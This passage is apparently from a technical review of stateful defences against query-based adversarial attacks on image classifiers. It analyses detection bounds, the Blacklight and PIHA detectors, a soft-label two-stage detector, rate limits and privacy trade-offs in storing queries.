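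Their detector converts each input into features and raises an alarm when the features of two inputs are within a distance τ of each other. The conversion scales distances by a factor between K_L and K_U. M is the average distance between two harmless inputs, and α is the probability that two harmless inputs cause a false alarm. The attacker adds random noise δ to an earlier query.

At least a share 1 − M/t of harmless pairs must be closer together than any distance t, because otherwise their average distance would exceed M. A low false-alarm rate therefore limits τ to at most K_U · M/(1 − α). The detector can catch the attacker's query only if the noise is no longer than τ/K_L, so

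detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α) ).

Allowing more false alarms raises this limit on the detection rate, and adding more noise lowers it. But the limit is loose. If K_U and K_L are equal and harmless inputs are 10 units apart on average, the theorem allows a detector with no false alarms to catch every query whose noise is shorter than 10 units. Most attacks move much less than that between queries, so the theorem doesn't explain why real detectors miss them.

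Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints of Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images from each of two collections. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker added more noise. The noise also made the attacker's estimates of the best direction less useful. *AdvQDet* (2024), which proposes another stateful detector, also describes the trade-off in earlier detectors as poor.

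The false-alarm rate also depends on the number of stored queries, because α applies to a single pair. If a detector compares each query with a million earlier ones, and each comparison independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 63 percent of harmless queries will cause an alarm. A detector that compares queries across all accounts therefore needs a much lower error rate per comparison than one that watches each account separately.

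### Harmless queries that look like a search

Some harmless users send very similar inputs. A security camera may submit thousands of images of the same car park, and a company may email the same newsletter to thousands of customers. A detector that uses only similarity can't distinguish these queries from a search.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to distinguish an attacker's queries from a series of camera images by using the classifier's scores, which they call soft labels. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift as the search proceeds. Lee and colleagues expect the scores for camera images to vary without such a pattern. The provider can see the scores even if it returns only labels, so the method can also detect label-only attacks.

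Their detector has two stages. The first groups similar queries, using a looser rule than Blacklight's and some secret randomness in the rounding. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second stage takes the class predicted for the first query and lists every query's score for that class in order of arrival. The Ljung–Box test then checks whether scores are correlated with those one or more places earlier in the list. The detector raises an alarm if a correlation that strong would arise by chance less than 2.5 percent of the time.

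Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of query sequence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. They tuned the second version of Blacklight for overall accuracy. The table shows how many sequences caused an alarm, with the result for CIFAR-10 first and ImageNet second.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Two-stage detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
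| Unrelated images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera images | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In a second test, the researchers hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 camera images. The two-stage detector found nearly all the attack queries. Its false-positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and averaged 6 percent on ImageNet, compared with 31 and 42 percent for Blacklight with its usual settings. The paper defines this rate once as the share of harmless queries that cause an alarm and elsewhere as the share of alarms that are false. If the first definition is right, 6 percent would still be far too high for a busy service.

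The test was also easier for the second stage because Lee and colleagues shuffled the harmless images, which removes any natural trend in their scores. The camera sequences in the first test kept their order and caused no alarms, but fading daylight or an approaching car could make the scores drift without an attack. False alarms also become more likely when a camera runs all day. With a 2.5 percent chance of error each time, 28 independent tests would be enough to make a false alarm more likely than not.

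The evidence that the detector withstands adaptive attackers is weak. Lee and colleagues ran two of the attacks that Feng and colleagues had adapted, and neither succeeded against the first stage within 50,000 queries. But in the same test, both also failed against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82 and 98 percent, so the new runs were probably weaker than the originals. Lee and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about the second stage and tries to hide the trend in the scores.

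The detector also can't catch very short attacks, because it needs at least 15 similar queries before it can act. On average, it needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The DPAttack runs that succeeded within 10 queries would have ended before the detector's second stage began.

### Rate limits, suspensions and stored queries

A provider can also limit how fast each account sends queries. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019. At that rate, the average Boundary Attack in their tests would take about eight minutes. To make it take a month, the service would have to allow fewer than 500 queries a day, which might be acceptable to many customers. For an attack of 49 queries, the limit would have to be fewer than two a day. An attacker with ten accounts could finish either attack in a tenth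 of the time.

Platforms that suspend accounts for forbidden content give attackers a reason to send fewer queries that get flagged, even if they must send far more that pass. The redesigned attacks by Debenedetti and colleagues do this. A stateful detector counts both kinds of query and would probably notice a million near-identical images. Combining account suspension with stateful detection would therefore make it harder for an attacker to reduce one kind of query by sending more of the other.

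The same methods can slow down model extraction. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector called SEAT that can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

All stateful detectors need some record of what users have sent, and Chen and colleagues warn that keeping queries longer than necessary puts users' privacy at risk. Their own detector can discard the image and keep only the 256 numbers, but these still describe what the image looks like. Blacklight's hashes reveal less, because they are hard to turn back into an image. But anyone with the fingerprints and the secret value could check whether a user had submitted a particular image that day. Deleting both sooner would protect users better, but an attacker would not have to wait as long before resuming a search.

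Even a complete record of queries can't reveal an attacker who searches on a substitute model. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest combining their detector with adversarial training on inputs that fool several other models. In their CIFAR-10 tests, this training reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks through a substitute from 59–74 percent to 14–16 percent. That is about the same as the trained classifier's error rate on unaltered images, which had risen from 7.8 to 14.6 percent with the training.
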